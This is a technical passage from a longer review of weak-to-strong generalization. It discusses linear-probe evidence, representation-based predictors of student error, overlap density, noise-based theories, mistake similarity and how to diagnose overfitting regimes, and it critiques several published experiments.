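Misfit exceeded gain in the previous section, and failed realizability caused much of the difference. If the student's pretrained weights stay fixed, a linear probe can measure how far the student falls short of expressing the true labelling. A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing an input. If a probe trained on true labels is highly accurate, that is evidence that the student already represents the concept linearly.

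### The procedure and its controls

1. Freeze the pretrained student before any fine-tuning on the task.
2. Run labelled examples through it and save the activations of every layer, either at the last token or averaged over the text.
3. For each layer, train a logistic regression on the true labels.
4. Choose the layer and the penalty on large weights by cross-validation within the training examples.
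5. Score the chosen probe on the test set used for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling.

Choosing the layer by test accuracy would inflate the result, because with 32 layers to choose from, the best score may be partly luck. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) avoids this by splitting the probe's data into ten parts and choosing the layer for each part using only the other nine. Accuracy on the training examples means little, because a linear classifier with 4,096 features can usually fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples.

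Even held-out accuracy is hard to interpret without comparisons.

| Compare the probe with | Mistake this prevents |
|---|---|
| The fully fine-tuned strong ceiling | Blaming the representation when the task is hard for any version of the student |
| The weak supervisor | Calling a concept available when the probe is no more accurate than the weak labels |
| A probe trained on shuffled labels | Missing a leak between training and test data |
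| A probe for an unrelated property of the text | Treating the concept as special when almost any property is readable |
| A classifier that only uses word frequencies | Crediting the student with information that the vocabulary gives away |

The probe with shuffled labels should score at chance on held-out data. If several questions share a passage, the experimenter should give each passage one random label. A score above chance then means that the probe recognizes passages that occur in both training and test data. Shuffling the label of each question separately would not reveal this. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires the probe to beat the word-frequency baseline by at least 10 percentage points on one of its datasets of moral judgements.

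*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) expresses a probe's score above chance as a share of full fine-tuning's score above chance. Burns and colleagues reported averages of 72% for the probe and 82% for fine-tuning, which gives a share of 22/32, or about 69%, if chance is 50%. But the 2026 paper's "frozen" probe also trains the token embeddings, so that the model can adapt to an unfamiliar input format. Comparing published probes therefore requires checking which weights stayed fixed.

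### From probe error to predicted gain

In the finite-sample theorem of Charikar and colleagues, the guaranteed gain shrinks by a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the squared error of the best head that the student could learn on its fixed representation. Even $\varepsilon = 0.04$, which looks like a good fit, makes this term 0.2, before constants and the terms for sample size. If the supervisor's error is 0.15 and the misfit is 0.10, the predicted gain is 0.10, which is half the size of the correction.

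For a linear head and unlimited weak labels, *Accuracy Is Not Value* gives an exact result:

$$\text{gain} = \|Qe\|^2 - \varepsilon$$

Here $e$ is the supervisor's error and $Qe$ is the part of it that no linear head on the student's features can express. In the earlier example with two inputs and true values (1, 0.3), $\|Qe\|^2$ is 0.04 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.09, which gives the loss of 0.05 found there.

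The imperfect representation therefore adds only $\varepsilon$ to the student's error, not $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, but calculating $Qe$ requires true labels. If the experimenter knows only the misfit $m$ and $\varepsilon$, the formula for linear students in the previous section limits the gain to $m \pm 2\sqrt{m\varepsilon}$. With $m = 0.10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.04$, this is 0.10 ± 0.13, so the student may be worse than its supervisor. A positive gain is certain only if the misfit exceeds $4\varepsilon$.

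This is a demanding standard for classification. With classes coded as 0 and 1, weak labels between 0 and 1, and a head with a constant term, the misfit can't exceed 0.25, so $\varepsilon$ has to be below 0.0625. To meet that limit, a well-calibrated probe needs an accuracy of at least 87.5%, or about 93% if it is equally confident on every example. At 72% accuracy, $\varepsilon$ is between 0.14 and 0.20. On such a task, students may well improve on their supervisors, but a misfit theorem for linear heads can't guarantee it.

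A probe trained on limited data tends to overestimate $\varepsilon$, which is defined by the best possible head. Plotting the probe's held-out error against the number of training examples shows whether the error is still falling. Ambiguous questions also raise $\varepsilon$ when the true labels are discrete classes rather than probabilities.

### Decodable, prominent and selected

An accurate linear probe trained on true labels shows only that a concept can be linearly decoded from the student's activations. The activations may hardly vary along the concept's direction, and a student trained briefly on weak labels may never use that direction.

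A concept is prominent if it lies along directions of high variance. Gradient descent on a linear head with squared loss and uncorrelated features fits a fraction $1-(1-\eta\sigma^2)^t$ of the target along a direction of variance $\sigma^2$ after $t$ steps of size $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, a student trained for 50 steps fits 99% of the target along a direction of variance 1 but only 5% along a direction of variance 0.01, even though both directions are equally decodable. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) bases its theory on this distinction, separating a representation into a principal part, which a reasonable sample captures reliably, and a remainder with little influence on new predictions.

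An experimenter can measure prominence by restricting the probe to the 16, then 64, then 256 directions of greatest variance and recording how quickly accuracy rises. Mehri and Schütze always use the top 16, so their probe measures a mixture of decodability and prominence. The concept can be present even when this probe scores low.

Even if a student represents a concept prominently, it may learn to predict another feature that matches the weak labels better. Suppose probes on a student's activations can identify, with 100% accuracy, both the sentiment of a review and whether it contains the word "great". The weak labels match sentiment on 85% of reviews and the keyword on 95%, while sentiment and keyword match each other on 82%. Training favours the keyword, so the student ends up 82% accurate on sentiment, 3 points below its supervisor.

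The problem shows up in the 18% of reviews where sentiment and keyword disagree, all of which the student gets wrong. To test for selection, experimenters therefore have to guess which other feature the labels might favour, and they need enough examples where that feature conflicts with the true concept. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of spurious correlations, too, a student that can represent the truth exactly may still do worse than its supervisor.

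A quicker check is to train a second probe on the weak labels, using the same activations. If the probe trained on true labels reaches 90% accuracy and the one trained on weak labels only matches the supervisor's 75%, the concept is linearly decodable, but training on the weak labels doesn't recover it.

### Probing before and after training on weak labels

Burns and colleagues used linear probes to test what they called concept saliency. On a subset of their language tasks, they fine-tuned the student on weak labels and then trained a probe with true labels on its new final-layer activations. Fine-tuning on the partly wrong labels made the true concept easier to decode linearly, raising the probe's average accuracy from 72% to 78%. This closed 60% of the gap to the model fine-tuned on true labels, and it was noticeably better than the accuracy of the student trained only on weak labels.

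The final probe used true labels, so its 78% is not an accuracy that weak supervision achieved. The increase also doesn't establish that the student uncovered a concept it already had. After fine-tuning, the activations contain a good approximation of the supervisor's predictions, which are informative about the truth. A probe could do better just by combining these predictions with the information it could already extract. To test this, an experimenter can add the supervisor's predicted probability as an extra feature to the activations from before fine-tuning and retrain the probe. If this also gives 78%, fine-tuning contributed nothing beyond the weak labels.

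Burns and colleagues probed only the final layer, which pretraining shapes for predicting the next word. The concept may have been just as readable in a middle layer before fine-tuning, then merely carried through to the final layer. Probing every layer before and after fine-tuning would settle this. Fine-tuning another copy on shuffled weak labels would show how much of the change comes from training on these texts rather than from the information in the labels.

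Burns and colleagues also tried to raise saliency without labels, through the extra training on unlabelled dialogue mentioned earlier. This increased PGR on predicting human preferences by roughly 10–20%, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. An intervention like this is better evidence than a correlation. But they acknowledge that some replies in the dialogue data may have come from humans or stronger models, so the student could have gained new knowledge as well as saliency.

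Their experiment with images keeps the representation fixed. It used labels from AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to train linear heads on two frozen models that had learned from unlabeled images.

| Student | Head trained on true labels | Head trained on weak labels | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 4.1 points | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 7.6 points | 42% |

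As linear availability predicts, the student whose probe was more accurate gained more from weak labels. It also fell much further short of its probe's accuracy, so probe accuracy is a poor estimate of how accurate a student will be after training on weak labels. Two students are too few to establish a trend.

### Probes and gains during pretraining

If the gain depends on what the student learned in pretraining, it should be absent early in pretraining and appear as the representation develops. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using hundreds of intermediate versions, or checkpoints, of two language models.

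Their theory describes a much simpler student. The inputs are random vectors that vary most along one direction $v$, while the true labels depend on a direction $v_*$. Pretraining finds $v$ by principal component analysis, and its usefulness depends on the alignment $\rho = |v \cdot v_*|$. A student that starts from random weights learns nothing useful, even from true labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the input dimension. If pretraining starts the student close enough to $v_*$, training on the weak labels moves it closer until the supervisor's systematic errors prevent further progress.

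This assumption requires the concept to be prominent, meaning that it lies close to the direction of greatest variation. The worked examples in the proof guarantee success only when the starting direction is within 0.6° to 6.1° of the true one, an alignment above 0.99. In simulations, starting about 50° away still worked. The theory doesn't predict that linear probes will track the gain, because it covers only target functions whose values are uncorrelated with every direction of the input. A linear probe on the inputs would therefore fail even if pretraining had found exactly the right direction.

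Some of the simulated gains also come from starting with a student that is already better than its supervisor. Yao and colleagues illustrate success with students whose alignment with the truth was 0.7 and 0.9 before training on weak labels, while the supervisor's was 0.5. But in another simulation, a student that started at 0.4 also overtook the supervisor when the learning rate was suitable, so the student doesn't always need to start ahead.

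For the language models, Yao and colleagues used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students, and 1-billion-parameter models from the same families as supervisors. The tasks were CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF, with 4,000 examples each for training the supervisor, training the student and testing. Students from the earliest checkpoints, such as the first 15 of Pythia, failed to beat the supervisor. Students from later checkpoints beat it, but their accuracy then fluctuated without improving further.

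The researchers also trained probes on each checkpoint's activations and compared the final-layer probe's accuracy with the weakly supervised student's accuracy over the first 50 checkpoints. The table lists $R^2$, the share of the variation in student accuracy explained by a straight-line fit to probe accuracy. Since every checkpoint of a model had the same supervisor for a given task, the $R^2$ values are the same for the student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor.

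| Model and task | Probe accuracy | Pretraining evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that probes predict the student's performance substantially better than the evaluation loss does. This is clear for Pythia but not for OLMo. With OLMo, the two predict equally well on HH-RLHF, and on CAI-Harmless the loss has the stronger rank correlation (an absolute value of 0.47, against 0.39 for the probes).

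Both probe accuracy and student accuracy rise steeply early in pretraining, so the correlation may only reflect this shared trend. Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next, instead of the levels, would remove most of the trend. It would also be useful to test whether later fluctuations in student accuracy match those in probe accuracy.

How informative the correlation between the student and the probe is also depends on which of the student's weights were trained. The main text describes a linear head on a frozen model, but the appendix describes fine-tuning with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which is more typical of training the whole model. If the model was frozen, the student and the probe were both linear classifiers on the same model's activations and differed mainly in their labels, so a correlation between them is hardly surprising. If all the weights were trained, the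 correlation is more informative.

### Evidence from newly invented relations

Mehri and Schütze avoided the shared trend by varying the task instead of the checkpoint. They took relations that language models already know, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. If "Europe" becomes "crab", a model that learns to answer "crab" for Paris should also do so for Munich only if it uses what it knows about continents. They fine-tuned all the weights of 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 such relations and tested them on held-out subjects.

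One study measured how well a probe could read the original answers from each model before fine-tuning. Across relations, the probe's accuracy above baseline correlated with later generalization at 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the number of answers, the number of training subjects, how often the subjects appear in pretraining text, and how well the model could state the original facts. A model's ability to state the facts was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74. Prompting the student to see whether it knows a concept may therefore give a misleading answer.

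When the fine-tuned models were wrong, their answers were also among the probe's three highest-ranked answers 21.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among the subjects. The pretrained model's own three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5% of the errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning builds on concepts that are already linearly readable. But all the training labels were correct, so the experiment doesn't test whether a student follows the concept rather than a supervisor's errors. Repeating it with labels from a weaker model that has learned the same invented relation would make it a weak-to-strong test. If gains depend on linear availability, they should be larger for the more readable relations when supervisor accuracy is equal.

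### What fine-tuning the whole student changes

A probe on a frozen model may understate what a fully fine-tuned student can learn, because training can alter the activations. Burns and colleagues found a 10-point gap between probing and fine-tuning, which suggests that this happens. A poor probe result therefore counts against theories that assume the student's representations are fixed, but it doesn't rule out a gain from full fine-tuning.

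Defenders of the linear theories can reply that fine-tuning changes each weight only slightly. If the weights move from $\theta_0$ to $\theta$, the output for an input $x$ is then approximately

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

This is a linear model whose features are the gradients of the output with respect to every weight. Theorems about linear students could still apply, with these gradients in place of the activations. If the model has a linear head, the final-layer activations are among these gradients, so the best linear predictor on all the gradients can't have a larger $\varepsilon$ than the best probe on that layer.

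Xue and colleagues make this argument, citing earlier work which found that language model fine-tuning largely behaves this way. They add that insights from their linear analysis carried over to experiments with fully fine-tuned models. Burns and colleagues also saw similar trends whether they trained linear heads or whole models. *Accuracy Is Not Value*, however, excludes nonlinear fine-tuning from its results because the student's predictions are then no longer a linear function of the labels. The rise from 72% to 78% doesn't settle whether the approximation holds, since activations can shift even when it does.

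An experimenter can check the approximation directly by calculating its right-hand side for the fine-tuned weights and comparing the result with the student's actual outputs on test examples. They can also test whether the outputs are linear in the labels by training one student on each of two supervisors' soft labels and a third on the average of the two sets, all from the same starting weights and with the same order of examples. If the approximation holds, the third student's outputs should equal the average of the other two students' outputs under squared loss and plain gradient descent. Cross-entropy and the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's updates, break this equality even for a linear model, so a mismatch under the usual training recipe wouldn't show that the gradients had changed.

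If the approximation does hold, decodability becomes a much weaker condition. A language model has billions of gradient features, while a typical experiment has only thousands of examples, so a linear model on the gradients can fit nearly any labels, including all the supervisor's errors. Whether the student repeats those errors on new inputs depends on how strongly the errors align with the student's prominent gradient directions.

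## Predicting the result from differences between the two models

Xue and colleagues compare the two pretrained models before either has learned the task. They calculate a single number from the models' internal representations, without using any labels, and report that it correlates strongly with the student's error across 200 supervisors. By contrast, an experimenter can measure misfit only after training the student, and a linear probe examines only the student. Other researchers have tried to predict the result from the mix of easy and hard patterns in the data, the number of dimensions each model uses, or how similar the models' mistakes are.

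### Which errors reach the student

The theory covers models that keep their representations fixed and learn a linear head by regularized least squares. Only the principal part of a representation, described earlier, matters on new inputs, so a model can learn only what this part can express.

If the supervisor's principal part can't express some component of the truth, its weak labels lack that component. If the student's principal part can express it, the student would have learned it from true labels but doesn't learn it from weak ones, so the student inherits the supervisor's error. If the student's principal part can't express it either, the strong ceiling also lacks it, so weak supervision hasn't made the student any worse.

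Let $y$ be the vector of true labels for the student's $n$ training examples. The matrix $P_w$ turns any vector of labels into the version that the supervisor can express, and $P_s$ does the same for the student. Xue and colleagues prove that, for large samples,

$$\text{average}\,(\text{student}-\text{ceiling})^2 \approx \left\|P_s(I-P_w)\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,y\right\|^2$$

The left side compares the predictions of the student and the strong ceiling on new inputs. If the ceiling is nearly perfect, this is also the student's error. On the right, $(I-P_w)y$ is the part of the truth that the supervisor can't express, and $P_s$ keeps the portion of it that the student could have learned.

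Xue and colleagues remove the true labels from the formula by taking the worst case over all possible labels. Their metric, $m = \|P_s(I-P_w)\|$, is the largest factor by which the matrix $P_s(I-P_w)$ can stretch any vector, and it lies between 0 and 1. The squared difference between student and ceiling is at most about $Cm^2$, where $C$ is the average squared label.

### Computing the metric

1. Run both pretrained models on the $n$ unlabelled examples that the student will train on, and save a representation vector for each example. If the head has a constant term, append a 1 to every vector.
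2. In each model, keep only the directions whose variance is at least $\alpha$ times the largest variance.
3. For each model, calculate the inner product of the reduced vectors for every pair of examples and divide by $n$. The result is an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, whatever the length of the vectors, so the two models become comparable.
4. Calculate $P = K(K+\beta I)^{-1}$. The effective regularization $\beta$ stands for explicit penalties and for other influences, such as early stopping. A direction of variance $\lambda$ gets the weight $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta)$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ a variance of 1 gives 0.91 and a variance of 0.1 gives 0.5.
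5. Multiply $P_s$ by $I-P_w$ and take the largest singular value of the product.

A toy case from the paper has only two directions that matter, the true labelling and a noise pattern unrelated to it. The student's principal direction is the truth, (1, 0). The supervisor's is $(\sqrt{0.6}, \sqrt{0.4})$, a mixture of truth and noise. With negligible regularization,

$$P_s(I-P_w) = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4&-0.49\\-0.49&0.6\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.4&-0.49\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

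so $m = \sqrt{0.16+0.24} = 0.63$. The supervisor's best prediction of the truth is (0.6, 0.49), which has a squared error of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. The student's principal part can't express the noise, so only the 0.6 carries over to new inputs, and its error is 0.16. The table repeats the calculation for supervisors with more or less of the truth in their principal direction.

| Share of truth in the supervisor's direction | $m$ | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain (reduction in error) |
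|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The student's error falls as $m$ falls, but the gain first rises and then shrinks, because a good supervisor makes few errors for the student to correct. The metric therefore predicts how well the student will do, not how far it will surpass its supervisor. In this example $m^2$ equals the supervisor's error, so ranking the supervisors by their own error would work just as well. Xue and colleagues give a second version, $\|P_s(I-P_w)P_s\|$, whose square equals the student's error here. The two versions performed about equally in their experiments.

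### Three experiments with 200 supervisors

In each experiment, Xue and colleagues fixed one student and varied the supervisor.

| Student | Supervisors | Trained part | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small molecular transformers | Linear head | ESOL, FreeSolv, Lipop |
| NV-Embed-v2, a text embedding model | 22 other embedding models | Linear head | Two sets of moral judgements from ETHICS |
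| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model | SciQ, Amazon Polarity, Cosmos QA |

They compared $m$ with the student's test error using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. They describe the correlations as high on all eight datasets. When they varied $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for Qwen-7B, the lowest correlation was around 0.6. This is the most surprising of the three results, because the theory doesn't cover full fine-tuning or classification error.

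The molecular supervisors all had two layers, with hidden sizes of 64, 128 or 256, and were pretrained for 1 to 50 epochs. Some supervisors of size 64 produced better students than some of size 128, probably because they had pretrained for longer, and $m$ reflected this. Among the smaller supervisors of Qwen-7B (at most 8,000 or 10,000 activation dimensions, depending on the dataset), the number of dimensions and the number of principal dimensions both correlated poorly with the student's error, while $m$ still followed the trend. Leaving out the large models makes it harder to predict error from size, but $m$ was tested on the same restricted set.

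### Whether the supervisor's accuracy would do as well

The supervisor's accuracy is a stronger alternative predictor than size. A supervisor with better pretraining will usually make fewer mistakes and also cover more of the student's directions, so its accuracy might predict the student's error just as well as that coverage does. Xue and colleagues don't report this comparison, although their experiments must have produced the numbers for it.

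A partial correlation would show how much the metric adds to the supervisor's error as a predictor. Suppose $m$ correlates with the student's error at 0.80, the supervisor's error correlates with it at 0.90, and the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.85. Once the supervisor's error is held constant, the correlation between $m$ and the student's error drops to 0.15. So even if the 0.80 correlation is real, $m$ could provide almost no information beyond the supervisor's accuracy. The metric would still have the advantage of needing no labels.

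In principle, $m$ and the supervisor's accuracy can give different predictions. Suppose the truth has three components with squared sizes 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the student can express the first two. Supervisor A expresses the first and third components, and supervisor B expresses the first and second, so both have an error of 0.2. A's student learns only the first component, for an error of 0.4 and an $m$ of 1. B's student has an error of 0.2 and an $m$ of 0. Neither student improves on its supervisor, but $m$ still predicts which student is better when the supervisors' accuracy is the same. An experimenter could look for such pairs among real models by comparing supervisors of nearly equal accuracy.

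The choice of settings is a smaller worry. For Qwen-7B, Xue and colleagues tried two values of $\alpha$ and, for each model, seven values of $\beta$, 98 combinations in all, and reported the best for each dataset. If $m$ and the student's error were unrelated, the standard error of a Spearman correlation over 28 supervisors would be 0.19, so the best of many settings could give a high correlation by chance. The lowest reported coefficient is around 0.6, which is too high for chance to be the whole explanation, but the reported coefficients are still too favourable. Picking the best setting also requires true labels. The other two experiments used the same settings for every dataset.

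For Qwen-7B, Xue and colleagues used a substitute for the representations in the theory, because full fine-tuning changes the activations. They took normalized activations from all layers of the pretrained models, after finding that the last layer alone gave worse results. To save computation, they kept individual coordinates with high variance instead of principal directions. Gradient features would be closer to the theory, and if they predicted the student's error better than activations do, that would be good evidence for the proposed mechanism.

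None of the experiments tests whether $m$ can compare students. A student whose principal part expressed nothing would have $m = 0$, the best possible value, because its strong ceiling would be equally useless. Any comparison between students also has to include the strong ceiling's error.

An experimenter with true labels can also test the theorem more directly than by ranking supervisors. They can calculate $\|P_s(I-P_w)y/\sqrt n\|^2$ and compare it with the measured squared difference between student and ceiling, which should match it in size.

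### Overlap between easy and hard patterns

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for the cause of weak-to-strong generalization in the training examples. A film review might contain an easy pattern, such as the word "terrible", a hard one, such as irony, or both. A supervisor that recognizes only the easy pattern will correctly label reviews that contain both. The student can learn to recognize irony from these reviews, and then classify reviews that contain only irony. It learns little from reviews with only the hard pattern, because the supervisor's labels for them are close to guesses. Overlap density is the share of examples that contain both patterns.

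Shin and colleagues use two steps to estimate which patterns each example contains. They first classify the examples on which the supervisor has low confidence as hard-only. They then score each remaining example by the largest absolute inner product between its representation and that of any hard-only example, and classify it as an overlap example if the score is high. An algorithm that detects abrupt changes in these values sets the thresholds for both confidence and the overlap score.

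Shin and colleagues tested the idea on 19 of EleutherAI's datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and a linear head on Llama 3 8B as student. They built training sets in which the share of detected overlap examples ranged from 0 to 100%. Accuracy generally rose with this share, in some cases from below the supervisor's level to near the ceiling. In a second test, an algorithm chose repeatedly between two data sources, one with 90% overlap and the other with 10%. On Amazon Polarity and DREAM, a reading comprehension dataset, students trained on the data it chose could outperform students trained on random samples from both sources. They caution that this won't always happen.

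Raising the overlap share also changes label accuracy. By construction, the supervisor is confident on all overlap examples, while the others include all the low-confidence examples. If the supervisor is right on 90% of overlap examples and 55% of the others, replacing an even mixture with overlap examples alone raises label accuracy from 72.5% to 90%. A student could improve because of the more accurate labels even if no pattern carried over. A fairer comparison would replace overlap examples with easy-only examples that have equally accurate labels, and keep the training set the same size. Size matters because a dataset with few overlap examples can only provide a small training set with a high share of them.

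The hypothesis is also hard to refute in its present form. Shin and colleagues expect students to do worse than their supervisors when overlap is scarce or when the detection is too noisy, so noisy detection could always explain a dataset with high measured overlap and no gain. In their simulations, most of the improvement occurred on hard-only examples, which suggests a more specific prediction. An experimenter could check whether the same is true of text, using test examples sorted by hand.

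### Supervisors that know enough but learned from noisy labels

In the theories of Xue and Shin, the supervisor lacks something that the student has. Dong and colleagues, in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, explain why students also improve on easier tasks, where both models can represent the truth well. They argue that the supervisor's errors come from noise in its own training labels, and that a sufficiently different student averages these errors out.

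They give the example of recognizing car brands. A supervisor that relies on the car's design makes errors that vary with the design. These errors look random to a student that relies on logos. If both models used the design, the student would copy the supervisor's errors.

Suppose the supervisor learns from $n$ labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$ and uses $d_w$ feature directions, its intrinsic dimension. The student learns from $N$ weak labels and uses $d_s$ directions. The overlap $d_{s\wedge w}$ counts shared directions, with partial credit for directions that are only partly aligned. Let $\kappa = d_{s\wedge w}/d_w$ be the shared fraction of the supervisor's directions. For linear heads on Gaussian features, the supervisor's predictions have variance $V$, and the student's have a fraction of it:

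$$V = \sigma^2\,\frac{d_w}{n-d_w-1} \qquad \text{student's variance} = V\left[\kappa + (1-\kappa)\,\frac{d_s}{N}\right]$$

The student inherits all the supervisor's noise in the shared directions and only a fraction $d_s/N$ of the rest, so more weak labels can't reduce the shared part. With $d_s = 100$, $d_w = 200$ and $N = 10{,}000$ weak labels, the student keeps 6% of the supervisor's variance if the overlap is 10 and 46% if it is 90.

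Simulations with these dimensions matched the formulas. With an overlap of 10, the student could beat both its supervisor and the same large model trained directly on the $n$ noisy labels, given enough weak labels and a moderate $n$. With an overlap of 90, it beat only the supervisor. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise variance from 0.01 to 0.0004, the student sometimes did not beat the supervisor.

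The simulated task is unusual, however. According to the stated settings, the target function has a variance of only about 0.0003, so a model that always predicts zero would have that same squared error. A supervisor trained on 1,000 labels has a variance of 0.0025, about eight times as much. With an overlap of 10, the shared directions contain less than 2% of the target's variance, so the student learns almost nothing about it and improves mainly by discarding noise. The simulation confirms the variance formula but doesn't show that dissimilar models transfer a real task better.

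Dong and colleagues also predicted people's ages from photographs, with a CLIP image model as student and five ResNet image classifiers as supervisors. They report that PGR was closely related to the models' dimensions and overlap. They took each model's dimension to be the number of directions needed to cover 99% of its variance. Since the two models' vectors had different lengths, they applied a random rotation to match them before measuring the overlap.

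The random rotation undermines the measurement because it gives an average overlap of $d_s d_w/D$, where $D$ is the longer vector length, regardless of what the models represent. With 50 and 100 directions and vectors of length 2,000, the expected overlap is 2.5, even if the supervisor's features contain all of the student's. The experiment may therefore be evidence that the number of dimensions matters, but it can't establish that overlap does. The matrices that Xue and colleagues use avoid this problem because they compare patterns over the same examples. With little regularization and many more examples than directions, the sum of the diagonal entries of $P_sP_w$ counts the shared directions.

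### Similarity of mistakes

Comparing the models' outputs avoids having to choose which internal features to use. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how similar models' mistakes are. According to Dong and colleagues, its extensive experiments found a strong negative correlation between model similarity and weak-to-strong performance, which agrees with their theory.

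Simple agreement is a poor measure of this similarity, because two accurate models must agree often. Suppose that on a yes/no task the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student, prompted before any fine-tuning, is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 62% of questions, and the student correctly answers 80% of the questions that the supervisor gets wrong. If they agree on 81% of questions, the student correctly answers only 48% of the ones that the supervisor gets wrong. The accuracies are the same in both cases, but the first student is much better equipped to correct its supervisor's mistakes.

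The two models' mistakes have to be compared using the student's answers from before it is trained on weak labels. After training, the similarity of their mistakes partly measures the student's improvement, because a student that has corrected many of the supervisor's mistakes necessarily shares fewer of them. The capability gap can also produce a correlation between less similar mistakes and larger gains, since a much larger student may both gain more and make different mistakes. Comparing model pairs with the same supervisor accuracy and the same student accuracy would separate these explanations. Measuring the similarity of mistakes requires true labels, as does measuring the supervisor's accuracy.

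### Where the predictors conflict

In both the representation theories and the similarity result, a student tends to remove mistakes that it can't easily express or wouldn't make itself. In that sense, dissimilar models gain more. But the kind of dissimilarity differs, because Xue's metric $m$ is high when the student has directions that the supervisor lacks, while $d_w - d_{s\wedge w}$, which uses Dong's overlap, is high when the supervisor has directions that the student lacks.

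If both models use the same number of directions, one kind of dissimilarity implies the other, and the two theories appear to conflict. Xue's favours a supervisor that covers the student's directions, and Dong's favours one that doesn't. The better choice depends on whether the supervisor can express the truth. If it can, $(I-P_w)y$ is close to zero and so is the prediction gap in Xue's theorem. A value of $m$ close to 1 would then wrongly suggest a large gap, because $m$ is based on the worst possible labels. If the supervisor can't express the truth, low overlap may remove noise but also prevents the student from learning the missing part. Overlap density has a similar limit, since the student needs hard patterns of its own but also enough examples that contain both these and the supervisor's easy patterns.

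In the slides *W2S*, Lei, one of Dong's co-authors, makes a related distinction between students that have new knowledge and students that use their knowledge more efficiently. Lei places Xue's and Shin's work in the first group.

An experimenter can test which explanation applies by changing how many true labels the supervisor learns from. With $d_w = 200$, increasing the number of labels from 601 to 1,001 halves the variance in Dong's formula, and the part of the gain that comes from removing noise should also halve. In the toy example with two directions, the supervisor's error comes from its representation, so the gain would stay at 0.24 however many labels the supervisor had.

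## Finding out which overfitting regime the student is in

The same pair of models can produce a gain after a short training run and a loss after a long one. In the epoch experiment described earlier, GPT-2-XL eventually became less accurate than its supervisor as training continued. The predictors in the previous section either hold training length fixed or treat it as part of a regularization setting, so an experimenter can't use them to predict when this will happen.

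A student might outperform its supervisor because training ends before it learns the supervisor's errors, or it might fit all of those errors and still outperform the supervisor, which is called benign overfitting. Both explanations predict that the student will be better than its supervisor at the end of an ordinary training run, so that result can't distinguish between them. The experimenter has to train for longer and check whether the student still outperforms its supervisor once it has fitted every wrong label.

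### What to record at each checkpoint

1. Train the student on hard weak labels, so that it is clear what fitting a label means.
2. Use the true labels to sort the training examples into those with correct weak labels and those with wrong ones. The student never receives this information.
3. Save checkpoints often, including at least ten in the first epoch.
4. At each checkpoint, record the share of correct weak labels that the student reproduces and, separately, the share of wrong ones. Count only examples on which it has already trained.
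5. On the test set, record accuracy on true labels and the share of the supervisor's errors that the student copies.
6. Continue until the student reproduces nearly all its training labels or its fit to the wrong ones stops rising.
7. Repeat with different training lengths, dataset sizes and seeds.

A student's overall agreement with the weak labels is not enough to identify its overfitting regime. If the supervisor is 80% accurate on a two-class task, a student that reproduces all the correct labels and none of the wrong ones has 80% agreement and is 100% accurate. A student that reproduces 90% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones also has 80% agreement, but is 84% accurate.

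The numbers in the following table are invented to illustrate three patterns, for a supervisor with 80% accuracy.

| Pattern | Checkpoint | Correct training labels fitted | Wrong training labels fitted | Supervisor's test errors copied | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early correction, then decline | Early | 97% | 10% | 15% | 93% |
| Early correction, then decline | End | 100% | 100% | 70% | 82% |
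| Benign overfitting | Early | 85% | 60% | 50% | 74% |
| Benign overfitting | End | 100% | 100% | 30% | 90% |
| Harmful overfitting | Early | 85% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Harmful overfitting | End | 100% | 100% | 78% | 78% |

All three students end up fitting every training label, so final training accuracy can't distinguish them. The first student ends with a gain of 2 points, but readers who saw only this figure wouldn't know that it had lost 11 points. The column for copied test errors shows whether the student has memorized individual wrong labels, which may be harmless, or learned a rule that repeats the supervisor's mistakes on new inputs.

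In a fourth pattern, the fit to the wrong labels levels off well below 100% and test accuracy stays high. The student may then be unable to express the errors, as the projection argument assumes. But a learning rate that decays to zero also makes every curve level off. To rule this out, the experimenter should train separate runs of different lengths, each with its own complete learning rate schedule. Increasing the dataset size at a fixed number of epochs also increases the number of updates, so one series of runs should keep the number of epochs constant and another the number of updates.

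### Early stopping in language models

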